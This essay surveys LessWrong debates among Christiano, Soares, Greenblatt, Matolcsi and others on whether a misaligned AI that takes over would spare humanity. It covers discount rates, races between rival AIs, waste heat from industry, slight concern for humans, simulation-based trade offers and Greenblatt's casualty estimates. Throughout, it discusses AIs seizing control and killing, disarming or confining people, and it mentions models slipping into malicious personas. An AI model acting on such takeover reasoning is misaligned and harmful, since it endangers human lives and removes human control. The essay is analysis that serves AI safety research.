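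The disagreement affects how much delay sparing humanity would cause. Someone who regards a scan as only a copy of a person can count only the livable Earth and the shelters as survival. Another commenter on LessWrong suggested that the AI could digitise everyone at the start and rebuild their bodies later, when resources were plentiful. This would cause as little early delay as uploading and give people physical lives afterwards, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks that the original person died in the scanner.

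### An AI that discounts the future

All these losses are small because the calculations give a galaxy settled in ten billion years the same value as one settled tomorrow. An AI might instead discount the future, which means giving a result less weight the later it comes. Christiano lists such discounting as one reason an AI might kill people, and Greenblatt lists it as one case where a slight wish to keep people alive would not be enough.

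If an AI gives outcomes a small fraction *r* less weight for each year they are delayed, a delay of *t* years reduces the value of everything it hopes to get by about *r* × *t*. At 1% a year, a month's delay reduces it by one part in 1,200. The expansion of the universe puts galaxies out of reach, which acts like a discount rate of 0.00000002% a year, so the loss from discounting at 1% is 50 million times as large as the loss of galaxies over the same month.

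Greenblatt roughly defines an impatient AI as one that loses much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. A discount rate of 0.0012% a year produces a monthly loss of one part in a million. Governments commonly use rates of a few percent a year to judge public works, so an AI could be far more patient than governments usually are and still consider restraint a significant loss.

An AI that discounts the future would also place little value on the vast, distant resources that make humanity's share look negligible. At a discount rate of 1% a year, anything that happens in a million years is worth practically nothing today, and most galaxies are much more than a million light-years away. Such an AI would care about the Sun, some nearby stars and, above all, the next few centuries. A two-year delay would reduce the value of what it wanted by about 2%.

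Greenblatt thinks that most kinds of impatience would make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from a plan that takes years and more reason to accept a deal humans offer now. Very strong impatience would even remove the motive for growth, because an AI that gave next year less than half the weight of this year would gain nothing by reinvesting in an industry that doubles every year. Conflict over the Earth is likely to be worst with AIs patient enough to build a huge industry but too impatient to delay it for a month.

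### Why rivals could not afford to wait

Competition with other AIs can make even a patient AI hurry. Christiano observed that a society of AIs gains almost nothing by going a couple of days faster, but one of them can gain a much larger share by doing so. He thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

Suppose two AIs each control half of the world's industry, and each half doubles every week. One of them stops growing for four weeks to protect the climate, then resumes at its old pace. Its rival doubles four times during the pause and becomes 16 times as large. If both then grow at the same rate until they have claimed everything within reach, the AI that paused ends up with 1/17 of the total, about 6%, instead of half, which is a reduction of 88% in its share.

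If *t* is the length of the pause and *T* the doubling time, the share left to the AI that paused is

1 / (1 + 2^(*t*/*T*))

| Doubling time | Size of the rival after a four-week pause | Share left to the AI that paused | Part of its original half that it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.05 times as large | 49% | 3% |
| Four weeks | 2 times | 33% | 33% |
| Two weeks | 4 times | 20% | 60% |
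| One week | 16 times | 6% | 88% |

If both AIs paused for the same four weeks, each would keep its half, and together they would lose one part in 65 billion of the reachable galaxies. With weekly doubling, an AI that paused alone would lose more than 50 billion times as much as it would if both paused.

If only one AI paused, that would not save the Earth either. Suppose the two industries together had just reached the limit of 24 watts of waste heat per square metre, with 12 from each. After four weeks, the AI that paused would still be adding 12 watts, but its rival would be adding 192. By the simple formula, 192 watts would eventually warm the Earth by about 48 K. An AI that cared about people but had a careless rival would do better to keep growing and use a few of its resources for shelters or scans.

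What a lone AI loses by sparing humanity depends on how many months it waits, but an AI in a race loses according to how many doublings it misses. Faster growth shortens the delay, so an AI without rivals loses less, but it also means that each day of delay sets an AI with rivals back further. With weekly doubling, a two-day lead turns an equal split into 55% and 45%.

A small but lasting slowdown can set an AI back as much as a pause. Industry at the heat limit would have to double about 34 times to become a swarm that collects half of the Sun's light. If consideration for humans made each doubling take 10% longer for one AI, it would be about three doublings behind when its rival finished, and would have about a tenth of their combined industry.

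These examples assume that the AIs divide resources in proportion to the size of their industries. The result would be harsher if they fought, because the larger industry might win everything. It would also be harsher if whoever reached a galaxy first could keep it, because with equally fast probes, a lead of one month would be enough to take every galaxy. But if the AIs agreed in advance how to divide what they found, a pause need not affect their shares.

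An agreement to limit heat should be fairly easy to check, because waste heat leaves the Earth as infrared light that anyone in orbit can measure. It would only need to cover industry on Earth, so both AIs could keep growing in space. But an AI with better factories in space would gain from such a limit, which gives the other a reason to refuse. Greenblatt therefore treats a race as fatal only if the AIs cannot coordinate and protecting people would require any one of them to give up a large part of its resources.

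Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources. He told Christiano that they probably differ over how easily a single AI could get so far ahead that nobody could challenge it. If Soares is right and one AI gets that far ahead, it could spare humans using a tiny share of its resources, and human survival would depend on whether it wanted to. If several AIs remain in competition, even those that want to spare humans might be unable to give up the resources.

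### An AI that could still lose power

An AI with no equals might still be vulnerable. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accepted in reply to Matolcsi that an AI certain of victory might give up little by leaving humanity alive, though he thought even that would be too much to be worthwhile. He thinks much of the sacrifice lies in the risk to the victory itself. If an AI delays its expansion by a year, humans or others could use that year to build a hostile AI, and an asteroid or some unforeseen event could destroy the first AI in the meantime.

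Ord's comparison shows that even a very small danger of this kind could matter. A year's delay loses one part in 5 billion of the galaxies. If the same year brought a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything, the expected loss from that risk would be 5,000 times as large. But an AI that rushed its expansion might also make mistakes in designing its successors or start a fight it could have avoided by waiting, and a very small increase in those risks would also outweigh a year's worth of galaxies. An AI that isn't yet secure would therefore choose between speed and restraint based almost entirely on which it considered safer.

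Matolcsi agreed with Habryka that a takeover could be very violent while the AI made sure that nobody built a competitor, but he did not see why it would need to hunt down everyone in Argentina. Greenblatt thinks that weaker AIs would be more likely to kill large numbers of people, because they would find it harder to win or keep power otherwise. He also notes that killing fewer people might help an AI that still needed human allies.

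An AI could guard people instead of killing them. Soares thinks it sounds much easier to take humans apart than to build a monitoring system that would catch every attempt to create another superintelligence. A commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to each human using little energy compared with what human bodies use, and even less compared with a trillionth of its resources. Christiano similarly thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion.

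Those fractions refer to an AI that already has enormous resources. Just after a takeover, it might have little more than today's data centres and factories, which is far too little to run billions of superintelligent police. An AI that cared slightly about people but whose hold on power was insecure might therefore confine them to shelters, or scan and store their minds so that they couldn't build a rival, instead of leaving them free on a livable Earth.

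## Whether a slight concern for humans would be enough

An AI with no serious rivals could probably keep people alive using less than a billionth of the resources it will eventually control. Christiano therefore thinks the debate should be about what the AI wants. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that the AI would gain so little by taking humans' share that even a tiny preference for or against humans would matter more. Carl Shulman, another longtime writer on advanced AI, said he agreed with Christiano "approximately in full".

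Shulman also objected to telling the public that everyone will almost certainly die. He compared such claims to climate activists saying that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill everyone. He wrote that most people care much more about whether they and their families survive than about who ends up with the distant galaxies. Soares replied that his post answered a separate question, and that he had not thought deeply about this one because he cares mainly about what becomes of the universe as a whole.

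### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano's main evidence is human behaviour. A trillionth of the world's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and on many other things that bring them no material gain. He believes humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to helping weaker creatures get what they want. He therefore says it would be surprising to be confident that AIs will care a million times less.

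Christiano also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, with many parts that arose for different reasons. Suppose a mind had a million independent preferences, each with a one-in-a-million chance of including some care for humans. The chance that at least one did would be about 63%. It would be much lower if the preferences all came from the same source, and nobody knows how independent an AI's preferences would be. But he adds that training would hardly ever penalise a preference this weak, so it might well survive.

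In September 2024, during the argument over Yudkowsky's thread, a LessWrong user reposted the longest exchanges on this question and asked for the best arguments on whether AIs would be "slightly nice". Several replies pointed out that language models learn from human writing, which contains a good deal of kindness, and that developers then reward them for being helpful and harmless. Others doubted that this is strong evidence, because a model can produce kind words without preferring kindness, and human writing also records how people have mistreated those outside their own group.

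Yudkowsky, as Christiano summarises him, puts the chance of kindness in AIs near zero because human kindness depends on many accidents of our history. For example, our ancestors traded favours, mostly lived beside their allies, and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano answers that if ten separate accidents each made humans somewhat kinder, kindness can't be very unusual, since other minds would have their own accidents. He is right that a long list of causes doesn't make kindness rare, but the list is a reason to expect kindness to be common in AIs only if training supplies causes that work in a similar way.

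Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans is almost as hard as solving alignment. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human kindness is full of particular details, and that a very different mind would probably fill them in differently and end up with something we would not recognise as niceness.

A reader of Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover concluded that if developers made an AI care about actual humans, and that care lasted once it became superintelligent, they would probably have aligned it well enough to prevent a takeover. On this view, a takeover would be evidence that the AI doesn't care about humans.

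However, something that is hard to produce on purpose could still arise by accident. Christiano points out that many people are kind to cows, even though evolution did not specifically favor this kindness. An AI could also care slightly about humans and still take over because it cared more about something else. Christiano said he could see lowering the chance of slight concern to 50%, but not to 10%. Soares gives a reason for a lower estimate but does not give a number.

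### How slight the preference can be

Even an AI that cares about humans might give them nothing. Let *v* be the value it places on human survival, as a fraction of the value it places on everything within its reach, and let *c* be the cost of sparing, measured the same way. The AI spares people if

*v* > *c*

For a month's delay, *c* is about one in 60 billion. That threshold is very easy to meet for an AI that gives human survival a fixed fraction of its concern, but hard to meet for one that values each person by a fixed amount and could want many other things across the universe.

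The reader of the Redwood Research notes gave an example of the second kind, though he thought it would lead the AI to spare people. His AI gets 1,000 points for every star it uses and loses one point for every human it kills. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, the value of eight million stars. But a month's delay would lose it perhaps a hundred billion stars, or 100 trillion points. Such an AI would accept a delay of less than four minutes to spare humanity. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person more than 10,000 times as highly.

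The outcome is different if additional resources become less valuable to the AI as it gets more of them. Suppose it values both its own projects and its spending on humans by the logarithm of the resources each receives, with a weight *w* on humans. If *s* is the share it gives them, it tries to make

*w* × ln(*s*) + (1 − *w*) × ln(1 − *s*)

as large as possible. The best choice is *s* = *w*, so a weight of a billionth earns humans a billionth of the resources. The result would be similar if the AI's mind worked like a group of factions that divide resources according to their influence, which is one of the ways Christiano describes it.

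Humans often divide their resources like this. People who love cars still give something to an animal shelter, partly because a second car adds less than the first. An AI whose goal gained as much from each new galaxy as from the first would have no such reason to divide its resources. Christiano's argument therefore depends on how the AI weighs humans against its other goals, as well as on whether it cares about them at all.

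An agent can also care about a creature and still have much stronger reasons to harm it. One reply in the 2024 thread noted that people spend far more on meat, milk and eggs than on animal welfare. But people eat meat because they gain something they care about, and Christiano's claim covers only cases where the gain from killing is tiny. The comparison with farm animals would be worrying if an AI had a strong reason to use living humans in ways they would hate.

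### When humans only break a tie

An AI might prefer a world with humans only when all else is equal, just as a builder might choose the site without an anthill if two sites were otherwise identical. Sparing people always takes some time or energy, so this preference would never save anyone.

Soares illustrated this objection with fish. He said he might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into something he valued more. Likewise, an AI's willingness to use a few resources on humans wouldn't protect them if it could use the same resources for something it valued more.

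Christiano thinks human concern for cows is more than a tie-breaker. He says we kill cows when it meaningfully helps us with something else, but wouldn't do it for arbitrarily insignificant reasons. That seems true of most people, though it is weak evidence about an AI, which might calculate very small gains precisely and act on all of them.

Another participant argued that working out how much sunlight to spare would take more computing than the sunlight was worth. Taken literally, this can't be right, because the Earth's sunlight carries about 9,000 times as much power as humanity uses, and no decision about one planet should need that much power for long. He also argued that people would complicate the AI's other calculations, which is more plausible, at least while most of its industry is still on the Earth.

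The risk of simple neglect is harder to dismiss. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt writes that human organisations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. Somebody has to notice the task, plan it and keep doing it. He thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, and that it is possible but unlikely that they would want people to live but never arrange it.

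### Caring about a substitute

Christiano and Soares spent the longest part of their exchange on what an AI would do for humans if it did care. Soares grants that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on human preferences in exactly the right way would probably give people a good future, but he doubts that it would choose the right way. For example, it might grant people wishes, and only those who were very careful would still be alive and well after using theirs. It might also try to satisfy a baby's preferences, and then have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

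Christiano answered that avoiding murder takes much less philosophy than this. If people were trying to help a weaker species and its members said they hated the plan, most people would try something else. Creatures that can talk can refuse a plan, and respecting others usually includes letting them run their own lives. Soares worried more about people accepting each step in a series that led to an outcome they would never have chosen than about a plan they would reject at once.

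Habryka expects an idea like kindness to existing creatures to change unpredictably as a mind becomes far more intelligent. He compares this to a person long ago asking why future people give nothing to the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Future people give nothing because they no longer think those words describe anything real, not because they have become cruel. An AI might similarly conclude that "human" or "preference" was a confused idea, and direct its kindness toward some ideal being it considered more worthwhile.

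Greenblatt found this implausible, at least for humans. It would mean that people who thought long enough would let existing humans die against their wishes so that the resources could be put to better use, and he expects most people would still want to keep them alive. His argument works well for humans but is weaker for an AI whose original concern came from training on text, because the AI might care about something the text describes without caring about the particular people who wrote it.

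Another participant compared this with how people treat animals they love. People breed dogs to be prettier or more obedient, and some would like to make every predator vegetarian. With unlimited power, they might replace animals with creatures they liked better. People rarely want to remake their friends this way, but he thinks that is partly because generations of people complained when others cared for them badly. After a takeover, humans could not correct a superintelligence by complaining.

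A simpler form of concern would avoid many of these problems. One reply suggested that the most basic way to respect someone is not to interfere, by setting aside a region with some resources and letting it develop by itself. An AI could do that without a complete theory of human values. But once a swarm surrounded the Sun, the AI would have to keep managing the light and heat that reached the Earth, so it would still have to know what people need and care whether they got it.

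During the exchange, Soares became somewhat more open to the idea that a randomly misaligned AI would keep existing humans and change them to suit itself, and he thought the argument supported a chance of at least one in a thousand. That would count as survival only for someone who accepts the changes. Christiano's point that keeping humans alive would take few resources doesn't resolve this, because the AI could have enough resources to leave people as they are and still prefer to change them.

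### Concern that comes too late

The AI would gain most of its resources long after people needed help. At the heat limit of 24 watts per square metre, industry would use about 12,000 trillion watts, about 600 times what the world uses now. A billionth of that is about 12 million watts, enough to feed about 1,200 people on food grown under lamps, which takes roughly 10 kilowatts per person.

Industry would have to double another 23 times before a billionth of its power could feed eight billion people this way. Once a swarm collected half of the Sun's light, a billionth of its power would exceed all the sunlight the Earth intercepts, but by then everyone might have been dead for decades.

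An AI that planned its spending over its whole future could solve this by spending early. A billionth of everything it will eventually control is worth about five years of delay, far more than shelters for everyone should need. But an AI that gave humans a fixed share of each year's budget would fail to save nearly all of them, even if it cared just as much in total. That share might still be enough to store brain scans.

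The same problem would get worse if AIs competed. In the September 2024 thread, Greenblatt wrote that an AI that gave humans only a millionth or a billionth of its concern might be unable to spare the resources for shelters during an all-out race, though he was optimistic that the AIs would coordinate before that happened. Once an AI was dismantling the Earth, people could live only in habitats elsewhere, which the AI would have to start building well before the ground became unsafe.

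Slight concern might also disappear over several generations of AIs. One participant expected early AIs to build successors, which would compete and build successors of their own, until the most successful values were those that best helped AIs gather resources. Greenblatt replied that a patient AI could prioritize gaining power for as long as necessary and pursue its other goals later. Competition wouldn't remove such an AI's concern for humans. But if the AI waited until the competition was over to act on it, there might be no humans left to help.

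### Rewards from civilisations that succeeded

An AI with no concern for humans might still spare them if someone else would reward it. In 2022, Soares argued against such hopes in an essay on versions of decision theory in which an agent considers how others predict its choices. Some readers had concluded that such agents are friendly to one another. Soares answered that an AI that wants paper clips cooperates only when doing so brings it more paper clips. He argued that humans who build such an AI by mistake have usually offered it nothing, and that a superintelligence would easily see through any simulation people could run on today's computers.

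Matolcsi proposed a better-funded trick in September 2024:

1. Some civilisation like ours aligns its AI and spreads through much of the universe.
2. It runs many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI, good enough to fool a newly powerful one.
3. If the AI in a simulation takes over, it must permanently commit itself to leaving the people free on their planet, before it becomes clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation.
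4. An AI that does this receives ten real planets. One that doesn't can expect, at best, a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over in the real world would then have to consider that it might be inside such a simulation. Suppose it values every planet equally. By sparing people, it gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it is simulated, so it should spare them if it thinks the chance of being in this kind of simulation is above one in eleven. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for every person the AI killed, and would give it just two planets if it preserved people only as uploads.

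He recognised that a single planet would be too little compensation, because the AI would also lose time. The successful civilisation would have to make up for the delay as well, and he thought people would readily give about one part in ten million of their resources. Under the plan, humans in luckier worlds would compensate the AI for what it gives up by sparing humans in unlucky ones, but the plan doesn't reduce how much the AI gives up.

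How much they would have to pay depends on how common the luckier worlds are. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, other versions of our history exist, and some may solve alignment. If a fraction *q* of the relevant worlds succeed and the rest fail, covering a cost *c* in every failed world takes at least this share of the successful worlds' resources:

*c* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

For a year's delay, *c* is one in 5 billion, which gives these prices:

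| Fraction of worlds that succeed | Share of their resources needed |
|---|---|
| One in ten | about 1 part in 550 million |
| One in a million | 1 part in 5,000 |
| One in a billion | a fifth |
| One in 5 billion | everything they have |

Soares thought success might be much rarer than any of these if one counts only worlds with roughly the same people as ours. He said that if success required 75 lucky coin tosses, or odds of one in 4 × 10²², the survivors would struggle to buy even one star for the losers. Matolcsi replied that small accidents change who is born and who falls ill, so over several years the odds could hardly be that extreme. If they were, he added, working on AI safety would be nearly pointless. Soares said the odds depended on how far back one looked, and agreed that a change 50 years ago could matter a great deal.

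Distant civilisations might also offer an AI resources in exchange for sparing humans. Greenblatt suggested something like insurance, in which any species that succeeds rescues others that fail. He guessed that evolved life ends up with about half of all resources and that one part in 100 million should be enough. Soares expected the insurance to require large contributions, because many species might fail for the same reasons. He also thought whoever contributed would be more likely to follow an alien whim than to want what we want.

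Other readers doubted that a promise made today to reward the AI with ten planets would bind people who had already survived and might have better uses for them. The AI could also run its own simulations that reward copies of itself for ignoring humans. Matolcsi thought some humans would offer more than the AI, because many people would give up several planets to save one Earth, while an AI that valued every planet equally would not.

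After he proposed a bet, Soares withdrew one of his objections. He had argued that a successful civilisation couldn't tell which doomed worlds had existed, and would spread its payments over countless imaginary ones. He later accepted that this would not ruin the trade, and that the share of aliens who would pay because of an agreement was not negligible. He still thought the plan amounted to selling humanity to aliens, and his best guess was still that humans would die.

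Habryka thinks trades like this can multiply the benefits of solving alignment but can't replace solving it, because if nobody anywhere solves it, nobody can offer an AI anything in return. If some do, the proposal gives an AI an additional reason to give up a small amount of resources. But Matolcsi himself doesn't expect it to prevent mass killing during a takeover, since ten planets are worth very little compared with a better chance of gaining control of the universe.

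### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimated these possibilities in the Redwood Research notes. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all living people to die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He counts it as extinction only if the takeover leads to everyone's death within 300 years.

He starts with industrial growth, and guesses there is an 85% chance that the AIs will be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them. He gives a 20% chance that slight motivation won't be enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or stuck in a race. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that people are safe from industrial growth, and a 30% chance of disaster.

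He then lowers the 30% a little. He sees perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care about people strongly, which would overcome many of those obstacles, and some AIs may not want to grow fast at all. That brings him to a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Two other causes add to the risk:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
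|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | kills about 30% of people on average, including the cases of extinction |
| AIs that actively want people dead or drastically changed | 4% | an 8% chance of very many deaths, including extinction |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | kills about 25% of people on average, including the cases of extinction |

If the three causes are independent, their combined chance of causing extinction is 22%, which he evidently rounds up to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die. That adds roughly 25 points, for a total of about 50%.

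The result depends most on his guess that there is an 85% chance AIs would be motivated to spare humans, which no experiment has measured. The reader who gave the example with stars put that chance at only 10–15%: about 1% for preferences from training, 1% for trade with humans in other worlds, and 5–10% for trade with aliens. Using that figure and leaving everything else in the first step unchanged raises the chance of an industrial disaster from about 30% to about 90%.

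Greenblatt says that moderate disagreements about his numbers shouldn't change what people do, and that humans who survived would still lose control of their future. A commenter under Soares's post had earlier given an estimate that implied a one-in-three chance that a takeover would kill everyone, but later called it too high. Greenblatt's notes are useful mainly because they distinguish deaths caused by industrial growth, which a slight concern for humans could prevent, from deaths in the takeover, which he thinks it probably couldn't.

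### Levin's case for more extreme outcomes

In a 2026 reply on LessWrong, John Clark Levin, who had written private notes on Greenblatt's estimates, says he thinks a future in which about half of humanity dies is unlikely, because people would resist desperately if the oceans were about to boil. They might defeat the AI before it became too strong. Otherwise, the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. For only some people to die as a side effect, he argues, the AI would have to care enough about humans to disarm them without killing them, but not enough to stop its industry from killing billions.

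He adds that societies often hold out until their defences fail, and then lose people very quickly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and armies protect civilians until they are defeated. Similarly, about half of the air accidents that kill anyone kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill a share such as 35% or 50%.

Levin's overall forecast gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a few humans surviving as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He says this implies that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. The 89% matches his forecast if the 63% consists of worlds without a takeover and about half of people die in the 8% group. His 29% isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 25%, which assumes a takeover. On that assumption, Levin's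 figure would be about 78%.

Levin rightly questions whether people would wait passively while the planet warms, but resistance matters most before an AI has full control. Greenblatt's industrial estimate begins after that point, when the AI may already have disarmed people. Shulman thinks it would have the resources for several superintelligent guards per person.

The air crashes are weak evidence, because a crash ends in seconds and nobody on board can move somewhere safer. Waste heat would kill people in the hottest regions first, so many could die while others survived near the poles. But if industry kept doubling every year after reaching the heat limit, the average surface temperature would reach 100 °C in about four years, and before then the AI would have to shelter the survivors or let them die.

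Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would make these decisions rationally. When current models defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a confused or deliberately malicious persona. He expects some misaligned AIs to behave like this and to attack humans even at great risk to themselves. Such an AI would not spare humans just because doing so took few resources, since it would not be weighing gains against losses.
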